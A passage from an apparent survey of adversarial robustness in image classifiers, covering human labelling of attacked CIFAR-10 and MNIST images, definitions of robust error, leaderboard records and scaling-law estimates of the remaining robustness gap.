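### What people see in attacked images

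The earlier experiments with altered MNIST digits showed that people often read a different digit after a change of 0.3 or 0.4. For the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work where ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people, and other work where changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. They list the network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained for 32/255 among those that may already be too insensitive. On ImageNet, a patterned change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

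Benchmarks on CIFAR-10 use a perturbation size of 8/255 and assume that such a change never alters what a person sees. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested that assumption. The researchers attacked their best network with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three of the researchers and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of those images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people also labelled the originals.

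On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, about 25 points below their accuracy on the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. The others showed no clear object.

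If people got all the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%. This figure is rough, because there were few labellers and they knew the project. Some of the original images are also hard to recognise, since CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Judging by the labellers' accuracy on the originals, 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error would occur without an attack. But the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might fool them more often.

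*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also reports an informal observation for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. People at a lecture saw images attacked at 8/255 and agreed with the attacker's target label. They had only a few classes to choose from, which makes agreement more likely.

### How each definition treats such an image

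Suppose the attacker changes a picture of a horse until people call it a deer. Whether a network makes an error depends on the definition:

| Definition of error | Network answers "horse" | Network answers "deer" |
|---|---|---|
| The original label stays correct (standard benchmarks) | no error | error |
| Moves that change the true label do not count (Suggala and colleagues) | no error | no error |
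| The answer must match the true label of the altered image (Gourdeau and colleagues) | error | no error |

Bartoldson and colleagues propose dropping the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which comes close to the second definition. Their network's robust accuracy then rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people rises from 90.5% to 96.5%. The new score probably overstates the network's robustness under the second definition, which would still count an error on a dropped image if a smaller change fooled the network while leaving the object recognisable. This may be true of some of the 727 images.

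Under the fixed-label definition, the best achievable robust accuracy falls only if the data contain a real deer image within 2ε of a horse image. Otherwise a classifier can answer "horse" throughout the ε-ball around the horse image and score perfectly, even if people would call some of the altered images in that ball deer.

Tramèr and colleagues describe a model in which this happens. In a simplified version, the true label is the sign of x₁, which is 1/2 or −1/2. A second number, x₂, is 1 or −1. It has little to do with the label in general, but it matches the label in 95% of the dataset because whoever compiled the data left out unusual cases. A classifier that uses only x₂ has a robust accuracy of 95% against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 0.99. But any attacker with ε above 0.5 can flip the sign of x₁, and with it the true label. The classifier then still gives the old label, which is now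 wrong, and the benchmark counts it as robust.

### Networks that ignore real changes

The same paper measured this fault in trained networks. Of the 21 MNIST digits that people relabelled after changes of 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label for a third, and a network trained on attacks of that size gave it for none. Networks trained with a larger ε matched people's labels less often, and those trained at 0.2 already did worse than the undefended network on changes of 0.3 or more. The percentages are rough with only 21 images, but the trend was the same for larger changes and for ℓ0 changes.

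For ImageNet, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for disagreement between robust networks and people using generated pictures instead of altered photographs. They made 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust networks labeled differently. Sixty people, ten per picture, then chose between the two labels. The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Their agreement should average about half, because exactly one network in each pair agrees with whichever label a person chooses. The informative comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

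The study shows that a network can be stable within a small ball around each photograph and still draw its boundaries outside those balls in places where people would not. It does not show that 4/255, the ε used to train the four networks, is too large, because the pictures are not small perturbations of anything.

### How robust the best networks are

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers the figure when a stronger attack succeeds. The table below lists its best results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by year of publication, except for the last row, which comes from a paper that is not on the leaderboard.

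| Year | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 73.7% |
| 2025 | 75.0% |

The 2024 figure is from the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached the 2025 figure, 74.97%, with a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it for 10,000 passes through the data, and its accuracy without an attack was 95.8%. MeanSparse, another 2024 entry, modifies a network after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under a stronger attack. Progress has slowed to little more than one point since 2024. When Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, the newest network on it was two years old.

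For ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel lists 62.12% as the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard. This result also comes from MeanSparse and was tested only with AutoAttack, so it may be a few points too high. The highest published robust accuracy appears to be about 71%, which Wang (2024) reached in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* with a very large vision transformer and web-scale training data. That was 11.4 points above the previous record.

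Robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The robust networks' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet at the attack sizes above, and by 17.5 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255.

Robust accuracy drops quickly as ε grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small network trained with one common method has a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 47% at ε = 8/255, 33% at 12/255 and 22% at 16/255. At 32/255 it is 11%, about as good as guessing.

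The limits compare as follows:

| Dataset | Half the smallest distance between classes | Size at which people have seen another class | What training achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.37 | 0.3 (about a fifth of digits) | about 90% at 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27/255 | 8/255 (a few per cent of images), 25/255 (reliably) | 75% at 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 23/255 (Restricted ImageNet) | 16/255 (single examples) | 71% at 4/255 |

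On MNIST, training uses perturbations larger than the size at which people change their minds about the label, and even slightly larger than half the smallest distance between classes. On the photographs, training falls well short of perfect accuracy even at perturbation sizes that are small compared with the distance between classes and that still let people recognise nearly every image.

### What explains the remaining gap

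The computed ceiling for the CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255 is 100%, and the best network reaches 75% on the test images. Yang and colleagues conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. In their experiments, the most robust methods had much higher accuracy on training images than on test images, with and without an attack. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the difference. But their evidence that the loss is not inherent in the data is the distance between sampled images, which would shrink in a larger sample. They acknowledge that close pairs may exist in the full distribution, and argue that these are too rare to appear in a test set.

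Other results suggest that the networks need more examples. Wu and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a generator. Its robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with only real images, 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one, and 73.6% with only generated images. The generator had learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so those images contained enough information to raise robust accuracy by about 17 points, but ordinary adversarial training did not use it. This makes it hard to tell a lack of data from a weakness in training.

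Network size also matters. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% for a small network with a fast training method, about 25 points below the record.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For generated images of perfect quality, it is

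loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. The fitted E corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times as many as their largest training runs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

The researchers infer that invalid images explain both this plateau and their estimate of 90.5% for people. The match between the two figures is suggestive, but the formula is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks, and Wu's transformer has since beaten the best of that family. E is the value that one training method approaches, and it doesn't limit other classifiers. The human estimate also includes mistakes that people would make without an attack.

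The labelling study gives a rough measure of how much of the gap comes from an ε that is too large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network failed on 2,629 test images, of which 727, or 28%, no longer showed their original class clearly. At least one person, or two of the four labellers, could still identify the other 1,902. The share of unclear images must be larger at 16/255 or 32/255, but nobody has measured it in the same way.
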